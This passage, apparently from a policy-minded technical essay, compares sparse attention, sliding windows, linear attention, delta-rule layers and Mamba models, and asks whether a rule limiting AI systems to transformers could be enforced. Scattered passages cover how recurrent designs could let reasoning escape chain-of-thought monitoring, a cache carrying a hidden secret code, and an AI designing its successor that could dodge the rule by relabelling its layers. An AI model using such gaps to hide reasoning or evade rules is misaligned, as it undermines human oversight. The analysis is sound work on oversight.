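Here $j$ runs over the indexer's heads, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token. The layer picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention over them. With 131,072 tokens of context, the layer attends to one token in 64. DeepSeek combined this method with latent attention. All query heads use the same selected tokens, so the processor can fetch each latent vector once for all the heads.

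DeepSeek built the model from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had full attention. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to match the existing attention weights, which were added across all heads for each query and rescaled to sum to one. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, while the indexer kept learning to match the attention weights.

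DeepSeek found no substantial decline on its own benchmarks, for short or long texts. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher than its predecessor. But it had also been trained on almost a trillion extra tokens, which may have offset any loss from selection. The comparison supports the claim that DeepSeek could switch to sparse attention without a visible loss, but it is much weaker evidence that selection itself does no harm.

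Attention now reads a fixed number of tokens, but the indexer has to score every token to choose them, so the total work for a prompt still grows with the square of its length. The indexer needs much less compute per token because it uses few heads, short vectors and 8-bit numbers, but it still takes most of the time on very long prompts. *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心, reports that the indexer takes 98% of the time one global layer of z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash needs to process a prompt of 10 million tokens. The article describes a proposed remedy, Latent Sparse Attention, which groups keys by content and searches the groups as a tree, so it doesn't have to score every key. It made the layer 22.7 times as fast at that length, though the whole model produced its first word only 2.2 times as fast.

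*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) found that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets of tokens, so a layer can begin with an earlier layer's selection. The paper also notes that GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 all use DeepSeek's method.

The start-up Subquadratic has built its business on avoiding this growth. On 2 December 2026, it released Savant, a model that accepts 4 million tokens (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*). The company says that Savant uses a form of sparse attention that examines only meaningful relationships between tokens, so longer contexts no longer bring the usual steep rise in cost. Whether that holds depends on how the model finds those relationships, because an indexer that scored every pair would do over 900 times as many comparisons at 4 million tokens as at 131,072. These remain a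 vendor's claims until someone outside the company has measured Savant's speed and recall at full length. A model may also accept more text than it can use accurately. Dotson notes that existing models with million-token windows become inaccurate well before the windows are full.

### Blocks and summaries

Native Sparse Attention, which Yuan and colleagues developed at DeepSeek before the indexer, trains the model to be sparse from the beginning. Each layer has three branches. One compresses overlapping blocks of 32 tokens into single keys and values, with a new block starting every 16 tokens. A second branch uses the attention weights on these summaries to choose 16 blocks of 64 tokens, which it reads in full. The third is a sliding window of 512 tokens. A learned gate $g^c$ for each branch controls how much it contributes:

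$$o_t = \sum_{c} g^{c}_t\; \mathrm{Attn}\!\left(q_t, K^{c}_t, V^{c}_t\right)$$

The window has its own keys and values because local patterns are easy to learn and could otherwise keep the other two branches from learning anything useful. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) reports a related effect in models that combine windows with linear attention, where shorter windows gave better retrieval from texts longer than those in training.

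Yuan and colleagues compared their sparse design with full attention by training two 27-billion-parameter models on the same 270 billion tokens, a better-controlled comparison than DeepSeek's later one. The sparse model averaged 45.6% on nine general tests and 46.9% on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 44.3% and 43.7% for the full-attention model. At a length of 65,536 tokens, the sparse model needs to read the equivalent of only 5,632 tokens for each query, which should make generation up to 11.6 times as fast.

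A smaller experiment, reported in the Latent Sparse Attention paper, gave a less favourable result. It used models of about 500 million parameters, with attention in a quarter of the layers and linear attention in the rest. On a retrieval-heavy test with 128,000 tokens of context, full attention scored 34.7, Latent Sparse Attention 32.2 and Native Sparse Attention 19.2. The researchers had an interest in beating the older method, and their models were much smaller, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on whether sparse training generally improves recall.

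DeepSeek-V4 goes further and stops keeping every old token. DeepSeek describes two kinds of layer in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Compressed sparse attention merges every $m$ tokens into one entry, then uses an indexer to select among the entries. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens at a time and reads all the results. In the heavily compressed layers, an entry is a weighted sum over its block:

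$$c_i^{\text{comp}} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } i} s_j \odot c_j$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the vector $c_j$ has its own weight, and these weights sum to one across the block. Both kinds of layer add a sliding window of uncompressed tokens, partly because a token can't read the summary of its own block without seeing later tokens. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each, and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

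The designs differ most clearly in what a layer keeps and what its softmax reads after 131,072 tokens:

| Layer | Kept | Read for one new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 131,072 tokens | all |
| Window of 4,096 | 4,096 tokens | all |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 131,072 tokens, plus indexer keys | 2,048, after scoring all |
| Native Sparse Attention | 131,072 tokens, plus about 8,200 summaries | about 9,700 tokens and summaries |
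| V4-Flash, compressed sparse | one entry per $m$ tokens, indexer keys and a window | 512 entries and the window |
| V4-Flash, heavily compressed | 1,024 entries and a window | all |

DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. Some of this reduction comes from using lower-precision numbers. V4 also has different training data, a different training algorithm and altered residual connections, so its benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of compression on accuracy. V4 has to recover the exact wording of older text from averages of neighbouring tokens, which V3.2 didn't have to do.

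V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, reuses caches across layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. Its long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.87 GiB for 1,048,576 tokens. If the example model had a 4,096-token window in all 64 layers, its cache would stop growing at 1 GiB. The long-range cache of V4.1-Flash would reach that size only at about 1.2 million tokens, which is more than the model accepts.

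### A transformer with a fixed memory

That all-window version of the example model is a difficult case for a rule about transformers. All its token mixers use softmax, and it has the usual heads, feed-forward blocks and residual stream. Yet it needs 1 GiB whether it has processed ten thousand tokens or ten million. For each new token, it updates a memory of fixed size and computes the output from that memory, as a recurrent network does. DeLise and Cromelin call this a "bounded-state recurrent computation".

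*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid et al., 2024) describes even an ordinary transformer as a recurrent network, one whose state grows by one entry per token, so limiting the cache only bounds the state. This description is mathematically sound but of little use for a rule, because it makes every language model recurrent.

The recurrent networks in use before 2017 blended everything they had read into one vector, and training determined what they kept. A sliding-window model gives each recent token its own entry, leaves the entry unchanged, and deletes it at a fixed age, however important it is. Recall within the window works as in any transformer. For older tokens, the model depends on whatever information later tokens' entries happened to pick up. Unlike a recurrent network, it cannot use anything more than 262,080 tokens back, except through text it has written in the meantime.

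The monitoring argument is another reason to call the all-window model a transformer. In an older recurrent network, a layer's output at one token feeds into the same layer at the next, so a chain of reasoning can continue inside the network for as long as the text lasts. The all-window model has no such loop, so a long chain of reasoning still has to pass through the written text, as Korbak and colleagues argue it must under full attention.

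The available evidence suggests that the all-window model is closer to a transformer for rules about hidden reasoning and closer to a recurrent network for rules about what a system can remember. For interpretability, it falls between the two. A head's weights still show which recent token it drew on, but that token may carry information from thousands of tokens earlier. DeLise and Cromelin could tell that the secret code had survived, but not which cache entries carried it.

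## Linear attention

The all-window model limits its memory by deleting old tokens, whereas linear attention adds every token into one fixed-size matrix per head. No token disappears at a fixed age, but the layer can't read tokens separately after adding them together.

### Turning attention into a running sum

In softmax attention, the exponential ties every query to every key. The layer can't compute $\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})$ until it has both vectors, so it has to keep each key for all the queries still to come. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, removed this tie. They first wrote attention with a general similarity function in place of the exponential:

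$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)}$$

They then chose a similarity that splits into one part for the query and one for the key, $\mathrm{sim}(q,k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$. The function $\phi$ is a feature map, which turns a vector into a list of numbers called features. Since $\phi(q_t)$ is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum:

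$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \big(\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q_t)\big)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}\Big)\, \phi(q_t)$$

The large bracket no longer contains the query. Each term in it is an outer product, a matrix whose entries multiply one number of the value by one feature of the key. The layer can add these matrices up as the tokens arrive:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\, \phi(k_t)^{\top}, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad o_t = \frac{S_t\, \phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}$$

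The matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state, and the layer uses the vector $z_t$ to compute the total it divides by. After each update, the software can discard the key and value. Each token takes the same amount of computation, so total computation grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically.

Katharopoulos and colleagues used a feature map that acts on each number $x$ separately, giving $x + 1$ when $x$ is positive and $e^x$ otherwise. This makes all features positive, which keeps the denominator away from zero. They reported quality similar to softmax attention on image generation and speech recognition, with generation up to 4,000 times as fast on very long sequences. However, *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) reports that this basic form of linear attention falls far short of transformers in language modelling.

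The names of these designs are a poor guide to whether a rule about transformers applies to them. Katharopoulos and colleagues called their model a "linear transformer" even though they showed that it was a recurrent network. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that the layer is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another using outer products. *Retentive Network* (2023) presents a closely related layer as a successor to the transformer.

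### How stored items interfere

Many recent designs simplify the layer further. They drop the denominator, as *KDA+* (2026) notes of models with the delta rule described below, and often use the keys and queries themselves as features:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\, k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

A head with keys of two numbers and values of one number is enough to show what can go wrong. The first token stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0), and the second stores 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The state after both writes is

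$$3 \times (1,\,0) + 5 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (6,\,4)$$

A query equal to the first key returns 6 instead of the stored 3, because the keys overlap and the second token adds 0.6 × 5 = 3. For the same reason, a query equal to the second key returns 6.8 instead of 5.

Putting the denominator back gives 6 ÷ 1.6 = 3.75 for the first key. This is a proper average of 3 and 5, but the wrong token still has a weight of 0.375. Softmax attention can make that weight much smaller if the model has learned query and key vectors that are long enough to multiply the scores by 10. The scores are then 10 and 6, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the first key returns about 3.04. The same multiplication wouldn't help linear attention, because the factor of 10 would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

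Keys at right angles don't interfere with each other. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), linear attention would return exactly 3 and 5. But two-number keys allow only two such directions, and 128-number keys allow only 128. Yang and colleagues point out that once a text is longer than this limit, some stored items must interfere.

### Softmax attention as linear attention with infinitely many features

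One way to reduce the interference is to use more features. The exponential is an infinite sum of powers:

$$\exp(q \cdot k) = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2!} + \frac{(q \cdot k)^3}{3!} + \dots$$

Each power is itself a dot product of features. For vectors of two numbers,

$$(q \cdot k)^2 = (q_1 q_1)(k_1 k_1) + (q_1 q_2)(k_1 k_2) + (q_2 q_1)(k_2 k_1) + (q_2 q_2)(k_2 k_2)$$

so the features for the second power are all products of two entries. The third power needs all products of three entries, and the $n$-th power needs $d^n$ features. The exponential is therefore the dot product of two infinitely long feature lists. *Understanding the differences in Foundation Models* (2024) uses this expansion to show that softmax attention, written as a recurrent layer, needs an infinite state. In this sense softmax attention is linear attention with no limit on its memory, and cutting off the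 series gives a finite approximation.

The table below applies this to the two stored values, again with scores multiplied by 10, and shows the memory the example model would need with heads of dimension 128. Each feature takes 1 MiB because it adds 128 numbers to the state of each of the model's 4,096 heads.

| Highest power kept | Returned for the first key | Features per head | State of the example model |
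|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.78 | 129 | 129 MiB |
| 2 | 3.58 | 16,513 | 16 GiB |
| 3 | 3.42 | 2,113,665 | 2 TiB |
| 10 | 3.06 | about 10²¹ | about 10²⁷ bytes |
| All | 3.04 | infinite | unbounded |

Many of these features are duplicates, such as $q_1 q_2$ and $q_2 q_1$, so a careful implementation would need less memory, but the growth remains steep. The KV cache avoids the problem by never building the matrix. After $t$ tokens, the infinite matrix is a sum of only $t$ outer products, and the stored keys and values are enough to compute any part of it. With full multi-head attention, the example model's cache takes 2 MiB per token, so a state that keeps the second power is larger than the cache until the text exceeds about 8,000 tokens.

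Shorter queries and keys make the second power practical. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) shrinks them to 16 numbers each, which leaves 273 features. This map had some of the best recall for its state size.

*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) tested how many powers a language model needs by training models of about 300 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, adding one power at a time. The training loss moved smoothly from linear attention's level to softmax attention's, and with all powers up to the tenth, the difference from softmax attention was negligible.

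Mongaras and Larson also started from linear variants that apply a function to the queries and keys first, including the one used by Katharopoulos and colleagues. Adding higher powers helped two of the three variants, but even with ten powers none matched softmax attention. They suspect that applying a function to each vector separately restricts the directions the vectors can take. The continuum between linear and softmax attention is therefore exact for the series above, but some feature maps that researchers have used fall outside it.

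Another experiment by Mongaras and Larson helps explain why recent models can do without $z_t$. They replaced the softmax denominator with a simple rescaling of the output vector, and the loss stayed close to that of ordinary softmax attention. Linear layers also commonly rescale each head's output, as *Muir* (2026) describes. But Mongaras and Larson's largest models had about 2 billion parameters, and their comparison relied on loss, which is a weak measure of recall.

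The series has one clear break where a rule about transformers could stop applying. Any finite number of features gives a state of fixed size, while exact softmax attention over the whole text requires a memory that grows with the text. But a rule that stopped applying there would exclude the all-window model, even though that model uses softmax in every layer.

### Forgetting and correcting

Extra features are expensive, so designers have mostly kept the state small and changed how the layer updates it. The simplest change is decay:

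$$S_t = \gamma\, S_{t-1} + v_t\, k_t^{\top}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed number below 1. RetNet, the design in *Retentive Network*, uses this update. So does Lightning Attention, which *MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used in a large language model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 100 positions back counts for 37% of its original weight, and a token 1,000 positions back for about 0.004%.

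Decay stops old material from piling up in the state, but it does not separate overlapping keys. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 in the example, the second key would return 5.9 instead of 6.8. The first key would return 4.5, of which only 1.5 would come from the value stored under that key. With a fixed rate, important and unimportant tokens also fade equally fast. Later designs, such as the state-space model Mamba-2, compute the decay from the current token, so the model can keep its state during one passage and clear it before the next.

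The delta rule deals with the overlap itself. Schlag and colleagues brought it into linear attention after finding that purely additive updates limit how much the memory can hold. The rule dates from 1960, when Widrow and Hoff used it to train simple networks. Dborin, in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, compares the additive update to a program that adds to a variable when it should assign a new value. In DeltaNet, the layer first reads what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference:

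$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^{\top}$$

The write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, depends on the current token. The layer scales keys to length 1 because a longer key could make the correction overshoot.

At full write strength, the first token in the example sets the state to (3, 0). Reading it with the second key gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is 3.2 short of the new value. The layer writes this difference:

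$$(3,\,0) + 3.2 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (4.92,\,2.56)$$

The second key now returns exactly 5, and the first returns 4.92.

| Method | First key (stored 3) | Second key (stored 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear attention | 6 | 6.8 |
| Linear attention with denominator | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Delta rule, full write strength | 4.92 | 5 |
| Softmax, scores multiplied by 10 | 3.04 | 4.96 |

The newest item is correct, but storing it made the older one less accurate. The state has room for both, since (3, 4) would return both values exactly. The delta rule misses that state because each update uses only the newest pair. The update is one step of gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, on the squared error for that pair. Yang and colleagues mention designs that fit the whole history instead, but say that more expressive updates of this kind need workarounds to train efficiently.

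The delta rule also changes the state only in the direction of the current key. When a text moves to a new subject, everything stored in other directions stays. Yang and colleagues therefore combined the rule with a decay gate $\alpha_t$, one number per head, in Gated DeltaNet:

$$M_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = M_t + \beta_t \left(v_t - M_t\, k_t\right) k_t^{\top}$$

The layer first shrinks the old state to $M_t$, then applies the delta rule to it. When $\alpha_t$ is near 0, the layer clears almost all of the memory before writing, and when $\alpha_t$ is 1, the update is the plain delta rule.

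Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens to see what each part contributes. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and asked the models to retrieve an item from filler text. The last three rows of the table give the percentage of items retrieved:

| | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decay | no | yes | yes |
| Delta rule | yes | no | yes |
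| Perplexity | 17.71 | 16.56 | 16.42 |
| Item in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long identifier in essays, 2,000 tokens | 47.0% | 47.6% | 84.2% |

Repetitive filler contains little worth storing, so decay can only do harm, and Mamba-2 loses the item. Essays fill the state with plausible material that DeltaNet cannot clear. Gated DeltaNet did well in both conditions, but its score on the number test fell to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens, twice its training length. RetNet, which has a fixed decay rate, had a perplexity of 19.08 after the same training, so letting the text determine the decay seems to help considerably.

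Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced, gives each key channel its own decay. A channel is one position in the key vector, and it corresponds to one column of the state. A diagonal matrix $D_t$ with 128 separate factors takes the place of the single $\alpha_t$:

$$M_t = S_{t-1}\, D_t$$

The delta-rule step that follows is unchanged. Gated DeltaNet would have to shrink both numbers in the state (4.92, 2.56) by the same factor, whereas Kimi Delta Attention could keep the first and erase the second. If all the factors are equal, the two designs are identical. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that Kimi Delta Attention still uses one write strength for all channels. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design described in *Muir*, removes that restriction too by giving each channel separate erasing and writing strengths.

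*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02, or 2% in perplexity, and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Among large models, Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet and Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, 2026).

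The delta rule weakens two reasons for preferring transformers. One is that attention weights show which tokens a head drew on. In the example, the result for the first key is 4.92, or 0.64 × 3 + 0.6 × 5. A researcher who saved the keys could therefore still work out a weight for each token. But these weights don't sum to one, and writing the second token reduced the first token's weight from 1 to 0.64. After thousands of tokens, each weight depends on everything the layer has written since.

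The other reason is the monitoring argument. It still holds for plain linear attention, because a layer computes its keys and values only from the output of the layer below. Under the delta rule, each write also depends on what the layer stored earlier, so a chain of steps can run from token to token inside one layer without passing through the written text. This chain is more restricted than in an older recurrent network, because each step can only transform the stored matrix linearly, but it breaks the separation that Korbak and colleagues relied on.

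### How chunks make training parallel

The update equations process one token at a time. This suits generation, but training this way would be as slow as training older recurrent networks, which applied a nonlinear function to their memory at every step. Because linear updates have no such function, engineers can avoid this slowdown by rearranging them into large matrix multiplications.

The usual method splits the text into chunks. If $S$ is the state at the start of a chunk, plain linear attention gives each token in the chunk the output

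$$o_t = S\, q_t + \sum_{\substack{i \,\in\, \text{chunk} \\ i \,\le\, t}} (k_i \cdot q_t)\, v_i$$

The first term covers all earlier chunks in one multiplication. The second is ordinary causal attention without the softmax, within the current chunk. After processing the chunk, the layer adds all the new outer products to $S$ at once. With decay, each term also includes a factor for the number of steps since the write.

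Splitting 131,072 tokens into chunks of 64 gives 2,048 chunks with 2,080 pairs each, or about 4.3 million pairs per head, compared with 8.6 billion for full attention. The layer needs 2,048 consecutive updates instead of 131,072. Apart from rounding, the outputs match those of the token-by-token calculation.

The delta rule complicates this because what a token writes depends on what earlier tokens in its chunk have written. Dborin explains the solution with a four-token example, but the two stored values show the same steps. Suppose both tokens are in one chunk and the state starts empty. The layer first computes each token's difference without the other's write, which gives provisional differences of 3 and 5. It then subtracts the overlap from the second, 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 3.2, the same number as before. In a longer chunk, each token's correction depends only on earlier tokens, so the corrections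 form a triangular system of equations that a processor can solve efficiently.

Yang and colleagues say that DeltaNet attracted little interest until researchers had a fast method of this kind. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) supplied one, and Yang and colleagues extended it to include the decay gate. On a single H100, Gated DeltaNet trained at essentially the same speed as DeltaNet and slightly slower than Mamba-2. A standard transformer was the fastest on texts of 2,000 tokens because its software was highly optimized. Kimi Delta Attention has its own chunkwise algorithm, which saves computation by restricting the form of the matrix that carries the state from one token to the next.

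The same weights can thus run in different ways. Plain linear attention compares all pairs of tokens in parallel, as a transformer does, when a single chunk covers the whole text, and it is a recurrent network when each chunk is one token long. A rule that banned recurrence would have to specify whether it applied to how a model trains, how it generates text, or the function it computes.

### The size of the recurrent state

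If every layer of the example model used linear attention, each head would store one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers:

$$64 \text{ layers} \times 64 \text{ heads} \times 128 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ MiB}$$

This holds at any length. Decay and the delta rule change the contents of the matrices but not their size. In the same 128 MiB, full multi-head attention could store the keys and values of 64 tokens, and grouped-query attention with eight groups could store those of 512 tokens. At the full context of 131,072 tokens, the multi-head cache is 2,048 times as large as the recurrent state, and the all-window version's cache is eight times as large as that state.

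*PACE* (2026) notes that the model has to read the whole state and write it back for each new token. At an H100's memory bandwidth, the read and write together take about 0.08 milliseconds, compared with 82 milliseconds for reading the full multi-head cache once. Each conversation still needs its own state, and *STEPQuant* (2026) points out that the software must keep it from one token to the next. Both papers propose storing the state's numbers at lower precision. Using four bits per number would shrink the state to about 32 MiB.

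At the full context, 128 MiB is 1,024 bytes per token across all layers and heads, and each doubling of the text halves that figure.

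## State-space models and their overlap with linear attention

Engineers also arrived at a fixed-size recurrent state by starting from the mathematics of signals and control systems instead of attention. A state-space model describes a system by a hidden state that changes over time, an input that drives that state, and an output that depends on it. The best-known language models of this kind belong to the Mamba family, and one of them, Mamba-2, computes the same function as linear attention with a decay.

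### The two equations

A state-space layer handles each channel of its input separately. Let $u_t$ be the number in one channel at token $t$, and let the state $h_t$ be a list of $N$ numbers:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,u_t, \qquad y_t = C \cdot h_t$$

The first equation updates the state. The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old state is kept, and the vector $B$ determines how the new input is added to it. The second equation computes the output $y_t$ from the state, using the vector $C$.

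The equations originally described a state that changes smoothly in continuous time. Text comes in steps, so the layer also needs a step size $\Delta$, the amount of time that passes between two tokens. In Mamba, $\Delta$ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much of the new input it adds. The layer multiplies each entry of the state by $e^{\Delta A}$, where $A$ is negative, and multiplies the input by $\Delta$. If $A$ is −1 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, the layer keeps about 90% of the old state and adds a tenth of the new input. If $\Delta$ is 2, it keeps about 14% and adds twice the input.

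### From S4 to Mamba-3

In S4, a 2022 design by Gu, Goel and Ré, the coefficients are the same for every token. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, explain what this allows. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

$$y_t = (C \cdot B)\,u_t + (C \cdot AB)\,u_{t-1} + (C \cdot A^2B)\,u_{t-2} + \dots$$

In S4, the weight of an earlier input depends only on its distance from the current position. Applying these fixed weights along a whole sequence is a convolution, which processors can compute in parallel. Engineers could therefore train S4 as a convolution and then run it as a recurrence. But every input fades on the same schedule, so the layer can't retain a name for longer than it retains a comma.

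Gu and Dao removed this restriction in Mamba (2023) by computing $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the current token. The layer can then write one token strongly into its state and almost skip the next. They also replaced S4's structured complex matrix $A$ with a real diagonal one, so each entry of the state decays separately. Since the weights no longer depend on distance alone, the layer can't be computed as a convolution. Training needed a custom recurrent routine that couldn't use the processor's fast matrix-multiplication units.

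Mamba-2 could use those units because it simplified $A$ again, to one decay factor for a whole head of 64 or 128 channels. Dao and Gu accepted slightly less flexibility for a routine 2 to 8 times as fast, which also made larger states practical. When both were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 6.09, compared with 6.22 for a slightly larger Mamba. But the simplification had a drawback, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba when both need the same computing resources to run.

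Mamba-3 makes three changes. The first is a more accurate conversion from continuous time to steps, which adds the previous token's input to each update:

$$h_t = \alpha_t\,h_{t-1} + \beta_t\,B_{t-1}u_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,B_t u_t$$

The second change brings back complex numbers as rotations. Suppose a model has to track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. If it rotates its state by 180 degrees each time it reads a 1, the state changes sign, and the sign shows whether the count is odd or even. A decay factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the state but never flip its sign. On this task, Mamba-3 scored 100% and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, on a scale where guessing scores about zero.

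The third change makes better use of the hardware. While generating text, a Mamba layer performs about 2.5 operations per byte moved to or from memory, far below the H100's limit of about 295. The multi-input version of Mamba-3 therefore writes four inputs into the same state at each step and reads four outputs from it. One generation step took 0.179 milliseconds in this version and 0.203 in Mamba-2, though the new design also ran on faster software written for it. Training took up to twice as long.

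Lahoti and colleagues trained each design at 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Perplexity | Average over seven tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 10.24 | 57.6% |

The team includes both of Mamba's original designers, and the gaps are small. All the models also trained on texts of only 2,000 tokens, a length that barely tests the capacity of a fixed-size state.

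### One function, two computations

In a Mamba-2 head, the decay $\alpha_t$ is a single number. It can therefore move outside the dot product when the recurrence is unrolled:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left(\alpha_{i+1} \cdots \alpha_t\right)\left(C_t \cdot B_i\right) u_i$$

Here $B$ absorbs the step size. The resulting expression is linear attention without the denominator, where $C_t$ is the query, $B_i$ the key and $u_i$ the value. The product of decays reduces the weight of older tokens. Dao and Gu call the equivalence structured state space duality.

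Three tokens are enough to check it. The first two store 3 and 5 under the same keys as in the linear-attention example:

| Token | Decay $\alpha$ | $B$ (key) | $C$ (query) | $u$ (value) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | none needed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The recurrent computation goes through the tokens in order:

$$\begin{aligned}
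h_1 &= 3\,(1,\,0) = (3,\,0), & y_1 &= 3\\
h_2 &= 0.5\,(3,\,0) + 5\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (4.5,\,4), & y_2 &= 4.5\\
h_3 &= 0.8\,(4.5,\,4) + 2\,(0,\,1) = (3.6,\,5.2), & y_3 &= 3.6 + 5.2 = 8.8
\end{aligned}$$

The attention computation has no state. It takes the dot product of every query with every key, then multiplies the results entry by entry with a mask of decays:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{decay mask}} \odot \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0\\1&0.6&0\\1&1.4&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{queries times keys}} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.6&0\\0.4&1.12&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{weights}}$$

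The 0.4 in the mask is 0.5 × 0.8, because the first token has decayed twice by the time the third arrives. The zeros above the diagonal are the causal mask. Each row of weights then gives one output:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 1 \times 3 = 3\\
y_2 &= 0.5 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4.5\\
y_3 &= 0.4 \times 3 + 1.12 \times 5 + 1 \times 2 = 8.8
\end{aligned}$$

If every decay is 1, the mask has only ones on and below the diagonal, and the layer is plain linear attention. A constant decay below 1 gives RetNet's update, and a token-dependent decay gives Mamba-2. Mamba-3 fits the same form with a more complicated mask. Its rotations can be applied to $B$ and $C$ instead, where they work like the rotary position embeddings in many transformers, except that the angles depend on the text.

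### Where the equivalence stops

Dao and Gu's title is broader than what they proved. They acknowledge in a footnote that the connection holds only for certain kinds of attention, and that the title pays homage to *Transformers are RNNs*. Those kinds exclude softmax attention, which would need an infinite state, so their result does not show that a standard transformer is a state-space model.

A finite state limits which weights a model can produce. In the first two columns of the decay mask, row 3 is exactly 0.8 times row 2, because older tokens reach the third output only through a state that has decayed by 0.8. More generally, Dao and Gu prove that with a state of $N$ numbers per channel, any block of weights on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$, meaning that its rows are all combinations of at most $N$ rows. If each of 1,000 later tokens has to copy a different one of 1,000 earlier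 tokens, the weights have rank 1,000, so a state of 128 numbers per channel can't produce them. Softmax attention has no such limit and can come very close to these weights.

The result covers only some state-space models. In the original Mamba, the entries of a state decay at different rates, so a weight is no longer one dot product times one decay. The layer can still be written as a triangular matrix of weights, but Dao and Gu note that it no longer resembles attention. The delta rule also falls outside the result because it multiplies the state by a matrix instead of a single number.

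The equivalence also concerns only what a layer computes with given weights, not how well a model will learn or perform. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, notes that the algebra can guide how to combine the two kinds of layer in a hybrid but can't guarantee that a given allocation will work on a task.

### A definition that depends on a name

A developer can truthfully describe a Mamba-2 layer as a state-space recurrence or as masked attention. Researchers already use both descriptions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, write Mamba-2 with queries, keys and values and list it among "linear-time attention mechanisms". *Linear Attention Architectures* does nearly the reverse, writing DeltaNet and its successors in the notation of recurrent memory. Those designs also fit the two state-space equations if the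 matrix $A$ may depend on the token. For DeltaNet it is

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\,k_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged.

These researchers chose their notation to make comparisons easier. But if a rule defined a transformer as a model whose layers use attention, and let the designer describe the layers, the designer could bring a forbidden model into compliance by changing the notation, without changing the model's weights or outputs. This is a serious weakness in the example rule, since an AI system that designs its successor would probably write the documentation too.

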